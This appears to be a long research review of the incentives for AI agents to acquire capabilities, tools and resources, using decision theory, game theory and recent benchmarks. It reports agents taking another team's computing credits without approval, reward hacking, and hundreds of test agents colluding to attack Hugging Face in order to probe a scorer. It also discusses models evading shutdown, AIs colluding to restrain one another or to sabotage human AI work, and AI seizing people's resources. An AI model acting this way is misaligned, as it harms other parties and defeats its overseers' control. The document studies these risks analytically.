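| Reject only what is worse at every q | Neither is worse at every q | Either |

An agent can also give some weight to the best case and the rest to the worst. It trains if the best case gets more than 30% of the weight. Two agents with the same goal, evidence and options can therefore disagree about whether to improve themselves, because they handle ignorance differently.

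An agent that judges options by their worst case favours the option it understands better, which can be the improvement. Suppose success is worth 100 units, and an agent in an unfamiliar setting knows only that its present chance of success is between 20% and 60%. It can spend 10 units on a well-tested tool that makes the chance exactly 45%, so buying the tool is worth 35 units. Acting now is worth only 20 units in the worst case, so a worst-case agent buys the tool. An agent that uses the midpoint of the range values acting now at 40 units, so it acts now.

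### Why an agent might refuse free information

Bradley and Steele show that a worst-case agent may pay to avoid free information. In their example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin flip selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent can bet on black, winning 3 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Before the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1. Once it knows the urn, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case is now a loss of 1, so the agent declines to bet and gets nothing. An agent that foresees this will pay almost 1 unit not to learn which urn was selected.

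The same thing can happen with training. Suppose a coin flip assigns the agent one of two training programs. The first has a chance of working somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6, and the two programs' chances add up to 0.7. Before the agent knows which program it has, the chance q that training works is exactly 0.35, and training is worth 44. Once it knows, q could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, so it judges training by the worst case and acts now, which is worth 40. It would therefore give up as much as 4 units of value to avoid learning which program it has.

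Bradley and Steele explain the problem by comparing the agent to a committee. One member might be sure that the first program works 60% of the time and the second 10%, while another believes the reverse. If either member were deciding alone, they would want to know which program the coin selected, because they would then train only with the one they think is better. But if the committee judges every option by its most pessimistic member, it will never train once it knows. Both members can see this, so both prefer that the committee not find out.

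A resolute agent could avoid the problem by planning to train whichever program it gets. Iskandar's definition of the value of information allows for this, since the agent chooses in advance how to respond to each possible answer. Such an agent can plan to ignore the answer, so free information can't make it worse off. Iskandar also proves that complete information never harms a worst-case agent. If that agent learned both its program's name and the program's chance of working, it could expect at least 44.

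Bradley and Steele think that a rational agent may have imprecise beliefs but must not be required to pay to avoid free evidence. They therefore prefer the last rule in the table, which rejects an option only if it is worse at every probability in the range. They prove that this rule never requires such a payment, although it sometimes permits one. Their proof helps defend the view that imprecise beliefs can be rational, but it doesn't help predict whether an agent will look at the evidence.

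These disagreements matter most for improvements that an agent has rarely tried. According to *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, agents with precise beliefs and agents with imprecise ones generally behave alike once they have so much evidence that more of the same kind would make little difference.

### The effect of overconfidence

An agent can also be overconfident. In the original training example, with q at 0.5, an agent that thinks its present chance of success is 70% when it is really 40% turns down training, which would be the right choice if its estimate were correct. It makes this mistake whenever it puts its present chance above 60%. An agent that is overconfident about training can make the opposite mistake and train when it shouldn't. If q is really 0.1 and the agent thinks it is 0.6, it expects to gain 14 units by training but loses 6 on average.

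An agent that is overconfident about everything may still choose correctly. Suppose q is 0.5 and each of the agent's estimates is halfway between the truth and certainty. The agent then puts its present chance of success at 70%, its chance after successful training at 90%, and q at 75%. It expects training to add 0.75 × 0.2 × 100 = 15 units, more than the 10 units it gives up to train, so it correctly chooses to train.

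Overconfidence also makes an agent less willing to check. An agent that is 90% sure that q is 0.6 rather than 0.1 values learning q at only 0.6 units, so it would skip the pilot, which uses up 2 units, even if the two values were equally likely.

### Whether language models can predict their own success

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked language models to estimate, before trying, their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could solve than for tasks they couldn't. Newer and larger models were not generally better at telling the two apart, though successive Claude models did improve.

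In another experiment, models worked through 499 longer software tasks and gave a new estimate after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had one agent write solutions to 100 harder software tasks. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

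| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Asking the second agent to look for bugs before it gave an estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so the model got no better at telling them apart.

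Estimates made during the work were no better for deciding when to stop. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The estimate fell slightly further on attempts that succeeded than on those that failed, so an agent that gave up whenever its confidence dropped would have abandoned many attempts that would have succeeded.

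Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro put its chance of success at 99% on average. An agent that believed this would see no point in training that raised its success rate to 80%. But Gemini's actual success rate was 22%, so for a goal worth 100 units, training with an even chance of raising the rate to 80% would add 0.5 × 58 = 29 units. Kaddour and colleagues didn't offer the agents any training, and neither they nor Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict how much an improvement would help. Their results are therefore evidence that models overestimate their present skill, which discourages investment in training, but they don't show whether models also expect too much from training. Developers have released much more capable models since Kaddour and colleagues ran their tests.

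### Whether models act sensibly when failure is costly

Barkan and colleagues also tested how models use their estimates. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts, one at a time. The model could accept or decline each contract, earning $1 for a correct solution and losing $1 for a wrong one, and it saw the results of those it accepted. It could solve half the tasks, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered. Each model went through 512 series.

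Experience helped some models. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting contracts about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model's average estimate of its chances of success stayed above 50%, even though Barkan and colleagues had told the models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates. Each model mostly accepted a contract when its estimate was above some cut-off and declined it otherwise. The utility function they inferred from each model's cut-offs always increased with profit, but this adds little, because any cut-offs strictly between 0 and 100% would produce an increasing function. The models also appeared to be risk averse, since their cut-offs were above 50%, but a model that had learned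 to distrust its own high estimates would choose the same way.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much less sensible behaviour when they changed the stakes. Models could answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, where λ ranged from 0.1 to 100 across the tests. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least

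λ / (1 + λ).

That is 50% when λ is 1 and about 99% when λ is 100. The models answered nearly every question whatever the penalty, and telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

The models' confidence estimates were still useful. On a very difficult exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini averaged −0.54 points after adjustment for the size of the penalty. When Wang and colleagues applied the formula to the model's stated confidence, its score rose to −0.09. A simple program that applied the formula would therefore have been a valuable tool for the model, even though it wouldn't have made the model better at answering questions.

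The two results are compatible because a model can have a consistent cut-off and still fail to move it when the stakes change. Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes at $1 and let models see their failures, whereas Wang and colleagues tested whether models would adjust to a penalty they had only read about.

Training can change how cautious a model is. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found that leading models ignored penalties stated in their instructions. When models were instead trained with rewards that penalized wrong answers, their caution varied with the penalty. But models that each trained with one fixed penalty did better than a single model that had to adapt to several. An agent trained this way might judge ordinary risks well and still be too bold about a rare, expensive attempt to improve itself.

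## How other agents change the incentive

An agent's chance of success can also depend on what other agents do. Suppose two equally skilled agents compete for a prize worth 100, and each can train first at a cost of 20. An agent that trains alone wins 80% of the time. If both train, they are evenly matched again. The table gives one agent's expected result after subtracting any training cost.

| | Rival doesn't train | Rival trains |
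|---|---|---|
| Don't train | 50 | 20 |
| Train | 60 | 30 |

Training gains the agent 10 units whatever its rival does, so both agents train and each expects 30. If neither had trained, each would have expected 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a best choice that doesn't depend on the other's, but both end up worse off than if both had chosen differently. Here the two agents use up 40 units between them, while the prize and each agent's chance of winning it stay the same as if neither had trained.

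Training helps an agent by raising its chance of winning and lowering the other's by the same amount. If training also created value, both agents could benefit from the race. For example, if two trained agents produced a prize worth 150, each would expect 55.

Repeating the contest can make restraint rational, but only if training wears off. Suppose training lasts for one contest, and each agent refrains until the other trains, then trains every time. An agent that trains first gains 10 once and loses 20 in every later contest, so it should refrain if its discount factor is at least 1/3. If training is permanent, the threat of retaliation no longer deters it. The first agent to train gains 10, and once its rival catches up, both expect 50 from then on, which removes the first agent's lead without punishing it for training.

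### Gans's self-regulating AI

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that an AI might refuse to gain power even when nobody could stop it. He starts with a "jungle" economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one. An AI that wants only paperclips begins with no strength but can use resources to gain it. Each increase in strength benefits the AI if the next person it overpowers owns more resources than the increase requires. If this is true at every level of strength, and the AI has always taken enough resources to reach the next level, it ends up with everything.

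Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals, and that gaining power requires one that specialises in accumulating power. This specialist would have different goals from its maker, become stronger and want the maker's resources. The paperclip AI would therefore face the same control problem that people face with AI. If it switched the specialist on, it would lose its resources and make no paperclips, so it leaves the specialist off.

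Gans's paperclip AI would still switch on a research AI to find better ways of making paperclips, because the research AI couldn't seize anything. The paperclip AI therefore invests in every capability except the ability to take things by force. Gans concludes that it would get its resources through voluntary trade, which couldn't leave people worse off.

Salib says this result rests on two contestable assumptions, that an AI can improve itself only through separate specialists and that it can't align them with its own goals. Gans accepts that if an AI could make itself stronger and hold its later self to its original goals, it might again take everything, and he says his paper can't settle whether this is possible. He also considers an AI that tells its specialist to collect resources, hand them over and stop. He argues that the specialist could never be sure it was no longer needed, so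 it would keep running and use resources its maker wanted.

That reply shows a conflict of interest, but the specialist's maker may still gain by switching it on. Suppose the maker is an AI that can make 100 paperclips alone and 1,000 with a loyal specialist, but would be left with none if the specialist were disloyal. It should switch the specialist on if the chance of loyalty is above 10%. It would also gain from a specialist that kept half of what it took. Holding back protects the AI less if it has rivals. If another AI is about to seize everything, even a small chance of a loyal specialist is better than none.

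### Whether AIs could hold one another back

Salib recognises that each AI might improve itself because its rivals might, even if it fears that the improved version would have different goals. He suggests that this could be a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, everyone refraining and everyone racing are both stable outcomes.

In the two-agent contest, whether an agent should train depends on the risk that training changes its goals. Suppose that risk is d, and that an agent whose goals change competes as hard as before, but its win is worth nothing by its original goals. If d is below 0.125, each agent should train whatever its rival does, and if d is above 0.2, neither should train. Between those values, each should do what it expects the other to do, so assurance that the other will refrain is enough for each to refrain. At d = 0.15, for example, if the rival refrains,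 refraining is worth 50 and training 48, but if the rival trains, refraining is worth 20 and training 22.5.

Salib argues that AIs could get this assurance more easily than people can. He draws on algorithmic game theory, the study of strategic choices by computer programs. AIs might show one another their code, and exact copies might infer each other's plans. Very few AIs might be able to improve themselves, and the first would need to coordinate only with itself. He adds that AIs might jointly stop people from building better ones by corrupting data, adding bugs or damaging hardware. That would require considerable power over people, so AIs that refrained from improving themselves might still be dangerous.

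The game theory supports part of this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) studies contests in which each player submits a program that can read its opponent's code. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both agents in the training contest submit a version of CliqueBot that refrains from training only when facing an exact copy, each expects 50. If one agent submits anything else, its rival trains and that agent gets at most 30.

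A program called DupocBot can cooperate with a program that isn't identical to it. It cooperates if it can find a proof, within a length limit, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. A theorem in logic shows that two such programs cooperate if the length limit is large enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

However, these programs make restraint possible without guaranteeing it. Two programs that always train are also in equilibrium, even if they are fully transparent. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the more general result that programs which read each other can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Transparency could therefore also support an agreement to acquire resources together.

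Duclaux and colleagues also show that when each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, if neither player randomises. In the training contest, both agents would train. Testing doesn't solve this problem if an agent can tell a test from the real contest.

In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. In one set, a program cooperated only if it assigned at least an 80% probability to its opponent being a type it would cooperate with. When signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about which program the opponent was, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. These figures depend on a library of eight short programs and on an assumption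 about two pairings whose results the researchers couldn't prove.

Imperfect detection can be enough to deter an agent from training secretly. Suppose an agent gets 50 if it doesn't train, 60 if it trains secretly and its rival doesn't notice, and 30 if the rival notices in time to train too. A one-in-three chance of detection is then enough to remove the gain from training secretly. But if training alone would give the agent a decisive lead worth 300 instead of 60, the chance of detection would have to be about 93%.

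It is doubtful that real AIs could reach that level. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time. But the strategies were short Python programs, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast such readable code with opaque neural weights. Even when an opponent's code is simple, it can be hard to use in a contest. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing an opponent's program was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' programs.

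Salib concedes in a footnote that reading another AI's code may be a hard problem, but the difficulty is more serious for his argument than the footnote suggests. He expects AIs to fear self-improvement because they can't interpret the parameters that contain their goals. If they could read one another well enough to verify that none was improving itself, they could probably also check an improved version of themselves, and would have less reason to refrain. It might still be possible to verify that a rival isn't training without understanding everything it values, for example by monitoring its computing use.

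The agents must also be unable to break the agreement. In these games, the program a player submits is the one that acts. But a real AI could show its code and later rewrite it, or its developers could retrain it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that people may adopt AI systems to gain an advantage over competitors, so any restraint among AIs would have to last even while their owners compete.

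Exact copies avoid some of these problems, but they may still not reach Salib's conclusion. An agent that uses evidential decision theory would refrain from training, because its restraint is evidence that its copy will refrain too. An agent that uses causal decision theory would train, because its choice doesn't affect its copy's choice. Also, AIs from competing developers wouldn't be copies of each other.

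An agreement among AIs is more likely to hold when there are few of them. If each AI has a 95% chance of keeping to it, independently of the others, the chance that they all do is 86% for three AIs but only 36% for twenty. Salib acknowledges that people would probably keep building capable AIs and that the growing number could break the agreement.

There is some evidence that AI agents cooperate at their own expense. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the OpenAI–Hugging Face hacking incident, in which agents ended their own runs to get information for others. But those agents were working together to trick an evaluator, which is closer to joint acquisition than to restraint. By contrast, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark in which models that reasoned better were more willing to defect in games played once.

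### When trade is better than taking

Trade gives an agent another way to get what it needs. In the original training example, instead of training, an agent could hire a specialist who has an 80% chance of success. Hiring is worth more than the 50 the agent expects from training if the fee is below 30. Trade can also encourage training, because an agent that can sell its skill has more uses for it.

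The same comparison applies to resources someone else owns. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that doesn't care about people and wants their zinc. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and people then decide whether to punish theft. Suppose buying is worth 60 to the AI, unpunished theft is worth 100, and punished theft leaves it with −30. If people lose 50 from theft and 20 from punishing it, they will punish it. The AI foresees this by backward induction and buys the zinc. If they would lose 70 from punishing theft, they won't do it, and the AI steals.

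When the AI is unsure whether people will punish theft, it should steal only if the chance of punishment is below about 31%. Resistance can therefore make trade the better choice without stopping every seizure, as long as seizing resources has a worse average result than trading for them.

Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish. People can still flee to a rival AI that takes less, or, if they can't flee, produce less after losing everything. In both cases the AI does better to take only part of their output each period if

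discount factor ≥ (S − T) / (S − s),

where S is what it gets by taking everything now, T is what it gets each period by taking part, and s is what it gets in each later period after taking everything. If these are 100, 60 and 20, the discount factor must be at least 0.5. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be patient enough. He warns that making AIs short-sighted, which some researchers have proposed for safety, could make powerful ones more willing to seize everything at once.

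Even an AI with only one chance to take anything might have a reason to pay people, because they could produce just enough for themselves until it paid in advance for future output. In Thompson's account, the worst outcome requires an impatient AI, no credible punishment and no means of escape.

This relies on people's future work being worth more to the AI than other uses of what they own. Thompson argues that it would be, because even an AI that was better at everything might leave routine work to people and spend its own time on harder tasks. But suppose machines running on the seized land and energy would bring in 80 per period. That is more than the 60 from taking part of people's output, so the AI gains more by taking everything, however patient it is. Even where patience does protect people, the AI still takes part of their output and gives them nothing in return.

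The law also affects whether trade is a real alternative. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that people and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma under current law, in which each side's best choice is to disempower or destroy the other. The paper proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that both sides could gain from many small exchanges. In Thompson's first model, these rights would raise the value of trade to an AI. But they would do little to restrain an AI that could ignore the courts and didn't need anything people produced.

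### One dominant agent or many comparable ones

An agent with rivals should also accept less risk to gain power. Suppose trade is worth 0.5 to an agent and a failed attempt to seize power is worth 0. If success would bring near-absolute power, worth almost 1, the agent should accept a risk of failure of up to nearly 50%, as in the earlier calculation. If success were worth only 0.55, because other agents would still limit what the agent could do, it should accept a risk of at most 9%. Tarsney adds that in a world of many powerful agents, seeking power may mean giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.

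The actual risk is also likely to be higher among comparable agents, because several of them can join forces against one that tries to take over. Gans's jungle model excludes such coalitions, so it fits a single dominant agent better than a group of equals.

Rivals can discourage modest investments too. Suppose ten equal agents compete for the prize of 100, each agent's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, and training multiplies strength by four. With only two agents, these rules give the original contest. With ten, the first agent to train raises its chance from 10% to 31%, a gain worth about 21, which just covers the cost of 20. A second agent would raise its chance from 8% to 25%, a gain worth only about 17, so only one agent trains. If the prize were worth 1,000, all ten would train.

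An agent that already wins nearly every contest has little left to gain from training. The incentive is strongest when an agent is close to a decisive lead, which is also when its rivals have the most to gain by stopping it.

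## What AI agents do when they can acquire tools, resources or skills

By 2026 researchers could watch AI agents decide whether to look something up, build a tool or take someone else's resources. These decisions are evidence about the incentive to become more capable only if the agents' task wasn't to become more capable.

Sometimes improving AI is the task an agent has been assigned. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. They suggest how much research Claude can do and how much Anthropic lets it do. They don't show that Claude would seek better AI as a means to some other goal, because Anthropic had asked it to improve AI.

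To learn about instrumental incentives, we need cases where an agent acquires something as a means to completing a different task. In some cases, the task permits and rewards the acquisition, such as when an agent can pay for a search before answering a question. In others, nobody asked for the acquisition, such as when an agent moves another team's computing credits into its own budget.

*Instrumental Choices* separates what models can do from what they tend to choose. Earlier tests showed that models can acquire resources and copy themselves when researchers prompt them to, but not whether they would do so during ordinary work. A low rate of acquisition may also mean that the agent couldn't find the opportunity, rather than that it was disinclined to take it.

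### Tools that are free to use

Language models often call tools for questions they could have answered correctly by themselves, which *SMART* (2025) called tool overuse. On 750 easy tasks in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls, about two per task. Telling models to use tools only if necessary hardly changed their behaviour. Prompts that discouraged tools more strongly also cut calls on hard tasks, where the models needed them.

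When only tools irrelevant to the question were available, leading models still called one 19.8% of the time, according to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), and the error rate for open-source models rose to 37.5%. An unnecessary call is worth making if it uses no extra resources and might catch an error, but that can't explain calls to irrelevant tools. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), four of seven models made redundant calls and performed worse.

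Free tools also use computing time, because the model has to process whatever they return. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found that when a prompt demanded maximum certainty, the typical model made 1.75 more tool calls after it had already succeeded. In the most extreme case, Kimi-K2.6 reran a set of tests six times although the code had passed them all. This resembles Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips, except that here the prompt asked for certainty.

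### Tools and information with a price

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 factual questions. The model could answer from memory or search for the answer first, but searching multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. The model got 22.6% of the questions right when it always answered from memory and 57.8% when it always searched. For an average question, searching therefore raises the expected reward only if the factor is above about 0.39 (0.226/0.578).

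With its reasoning mode off, the model looked up 97.7% of the questions, regardless of the penalty for searching. With reasoning on, it looked up 61.4% but adapted only weakly to the penalty. It adapted much better when Ding and colleagues also gave it an estimate of its own chance of being right, corrected for overconfidence. It then searched more when the penalty was low and less when it was high, although its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

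They found a larger effect in a game with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The player can open boxes to check them, but each check shrinks the prize. Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 23% of games when it wasn't told each box's probability of holding the prize, and in 94% when it was. Much of that gap is due to the missing information, since no player can reliably find the best strategy without the probabilities. The model also needed to reason, because with the probabilities but no reasoning it followed the best strategy in only 20% of games.

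Training a model on rewards that include penalties doesn't necessarily make it sensitive to their size. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to read data files whose format it had to guess or test, and reduced its reward each time it tested a format or tried to run code. The trained model always tested before running any code, whatever the relative size of the two penalties. When it also received estimates of the likely formats during training, its choices varied with the relative penalties.

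### Building a tool for later use

*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) is the experiment that comes closest to testing how agents invest in capabilities. An agent faces 60 maths problems of eight types, one at a time, and can write at most three reusable scripts. Each script solves every later problem of its type, earning one point per problem. Three types are common and five are rare, but the agent doesn't know which are which, so it may do better to wait until a type comes up again before writing a script for it.

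Wang and Xu also turned the same sequences into a game about coloured balls, in which the agent chose up to three colours to collect. In an intermediate version, the agent had to supply code to claim a type of problem, but earned the points whether or not the code worked. The table shows the share of each model's choices that it made the first time it saw a type or colour.

| Model | Coloured balls | Code required but not checked | Working scripts |
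|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 39% | 100% |

Choosing at first sight was not obviously a mistake, because an agent that knows nothing about the frequencies would expect almost the same score from choosing at once (36.7 points) as from waiting for a second appearance (37.0). On these sequences, however, waiting scores 43.0 and choosing at once scores 34.6. The difference between the columns is more informative, because each model faced the same decision and changed its behaviour when it had to write code.

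Wang and Xu then charged Claude Haiku a fee for each choice. At 24 points, almost no choice was worth making, because even a common type comes up only about 17 times. With three choices available, Haiku took 5.7% of new colours at first sight, down from 22.7% without a fee. When it had to supply code, the share stayed near 100% despite the fee.

They conclude that price affects abstract choices but not coding choices. Their figures show that its effect was limited even on abstract choices. When Haiku could pick only one colour, it picked one in every session, whether the fee was 0, 10 or 24. At 24 it lost 10.5 points on average, which it could have avoided by picking nothing. The fee mostly made Haiku wait longer before picking.

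Wang and Xu suspect that this behaviour comes from training. Developers usually train coding models on unrelated problems with separate rewards, so a tool built for one problem never helps with the next. To test whether patience would transfer, they trained a version of Qwen on the ball game. Its first-sight choices fell from 74% to 6%, and it was just as patient with coins or arrows, but the benefit disappeared on real maths problems. They ran both GPT models with reasoning off and think reasoning is unlikely to close the gap, but this is worth testing because reasoning had a large effect in Ding and colleagues' experiments.

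Price affects what models choose when they shop for someone else. In *PriceBench* (2026), 21 models were less likely to choose a booking when it cost more, while two small ones showed no useful response. But in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), doubling a price had only a modest effect on how often agents chose the cheaper product. These agents were spending a user's money on what the user wanted, so the results are weak evidence of what they would give up for better tools of their own.

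Outside help seems to improve decisions about tools. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that search agents gained nothing from a larger allowance of tool calls until a tracker showed them their budget. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, trained a separate program to decide how many tools an agent should get, which cut the average from 7 to 4.4 with about the same task success. An agent that is poor at judging whether a tool is worthwhile may therefore still end up with the right tools if developers build that judgment into the software around it.

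### Tests of instrumental goals

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written tasks in six categories, including evading shutdown, hacking computer systems and making copies of itself. Another model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour. Later studies reused the tasks with other models.

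*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 saved versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from successive stages of its training. The rate of instrumental answers was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2% after training on preferences between answers. During reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the rate peaked at 46.1% and then fell to 11.8% in the finished model. The peak was nearly double the original rate and the final rate was less than half of it, so a study's conclusion about the effect of training would depend on which versions it tested.

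These rates depend heavily on the judge. At the peak, a second judge agreed with the first on 55% of answers. The first judge had flagged 46% of them, so a second judge that flagged answers at random would have agreed 46% to 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 88% for the finished model, but a judge that never flagged anything would also have agreed 88% of the time. Alparslan and colleagues advise caution about the absolute rates. They also found that the framing of the scenarios, such as openly harmful wording, explained about 15% of the variation in scores.

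The wording of the instructions matters far more. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added one of two short suffixes to the InstrumentalEval prompts. The first encouraged models to preserve their ability to act and to keep control of the resources they needed. The second forbade deception, resisting shutdown and self-copying. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct model gave instrumental answers 82% of the time with the first suffix and 3% with the second. The 82% mostly measures how well the model follows a request to behave this way, so it is closer to a measure of assigned behaviour than of chosen behaviour. Hoscilowicz compared only these two conditions, so the study doesn't show how the model behaves without a suffix.

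### Shortcuts that agents could take

*Instrumental Choices* tested agents in working computer environments rather than through written answers. Ten models each did seven office tasks three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. In one task, the agent must keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It can request an extension or take credits from another team without the approval that policy requires. The prompt doesn't mention this shortcut, and a program scores each run on the agent's actions, not its stated reasons.

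Agents took a shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models took 57 of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. The conditions had very different effects.

| Condition | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

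The drop from 17 to 1 is the best evidence in these experiments for instrumental behaviour, because the agents had permission in both conditions and only the usefulness of the shortcut changed. Agents that took whatever was available out of habit would have kept taking the shortcut. A review of the records confirmed 83 shortcut cases, and in 74 of them the agents tried the official route first. When the official route failed in the cloud task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

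Higher stakes had no effect, which is consistent with instrumental reasoning because the break-even rule predicts it. The experiment raised the stakes only when the official route was open, and with an open route agents completed 98.9% of their tasks. A shortcut could hardly improve on that, however much the task mattered. Higher stakes should make a difference when the official route is blocked, but no condition combined the two.

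The 37 runs with a blocked route came mostly from a few tasks and models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. The effect also seems easy to reduce. In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs, but in only 4 of 18 when reminded of the policy. Giving them an approved way to report the problem worked equally well.

### Acquisition that nobody requested

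Outside such experiments, the evidence comes from incidents. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the system that trained ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, by reinforcement learning in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). During training, ROME reportedly used computing resources in ways nobody had asked for. Whether this was instrumental depends on whether the resources helped ROME with its training tasks. If they didn't increase its reward, ROME more likely imitated something in its training data or acted by chance while trying things out.

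The incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is much better documented. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the ability of tens of thousands of agents to exploit software flaws. About 1,200 of them, which should have been isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaws they had to exploit couldn't be exploited.

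According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the test's scorer worked, not by stealing the answers. The agents already knew how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them, and they wanted to know how to pass that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included such a check.

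This fits the account of information as an instrumental goal. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and facts about the scorer would have changed what they submitted. To get those facts, they acquired allies and access to computer systems. METR describes agents that joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. However, some risked their own scores to help the group, which is hard to explain if each was pursuing only its own result.

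The number of agents involved doesn't show how common such behaviour is in general. At most about 6% of the agents that OpenAI launched joined the exchange of messages, but many of the others had solvable tasks or never discovered the exchange. METR also had so many records that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

### Reasoning, habit, reward hacking and imitation

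An agent that acquires a tool, resource or skill may have worked out that having it would help. It may instead be repeating a habit that training rewarded, whether or not the habit helps now. It may be reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Or it may be imitating the AI characters in its training data, many of whom resist shutdown and seize resources.

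Habit best explains the results on ordinary tools. Agents kept calling irrelevant tools, testing before every attempt and writing scripts as soon as they saw a task, even when doing so was no longer worthwhile. Imitation is hardest to rule out in InstrumentalEval, where models only write about dramatic situations. It explains the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* less well, because the tasks were dull office problems and models almost stopped taking the shortcuts when they had no use.

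An agent can both reward hack and reason instrumentally, since reward hacking concerns what it is after and instrumental reasoning concerns how it chooses its means. The agents at Hugging Face seem to have done both. Training may have taught them to care so much about the score. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

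An experiment based on the training example could separate these explanations. Researchers would offer an agent a tool for programming tasks, keeping the example's odds and rewards but varying the fee. They would tell the agent all the numbers so that overconfidence couldn't distort its choice. As before, the break-even fee is 20 points for one task and 40 for two.

| Change | Instrumental reasoning | Habit | Imitation |
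|---|---|---|---|
| Fee rises from 15 to 25, with one task | Stops buying | Keeps buying | Keeps buying |
| A second task is added, with the fee at 25 | Buys again | No change | No change |
| Same odds, but coloured balls instead of code | No change | May change | Little change |
| Story about a powerful AI replaces a plain description | No change | Little change | Buys more |

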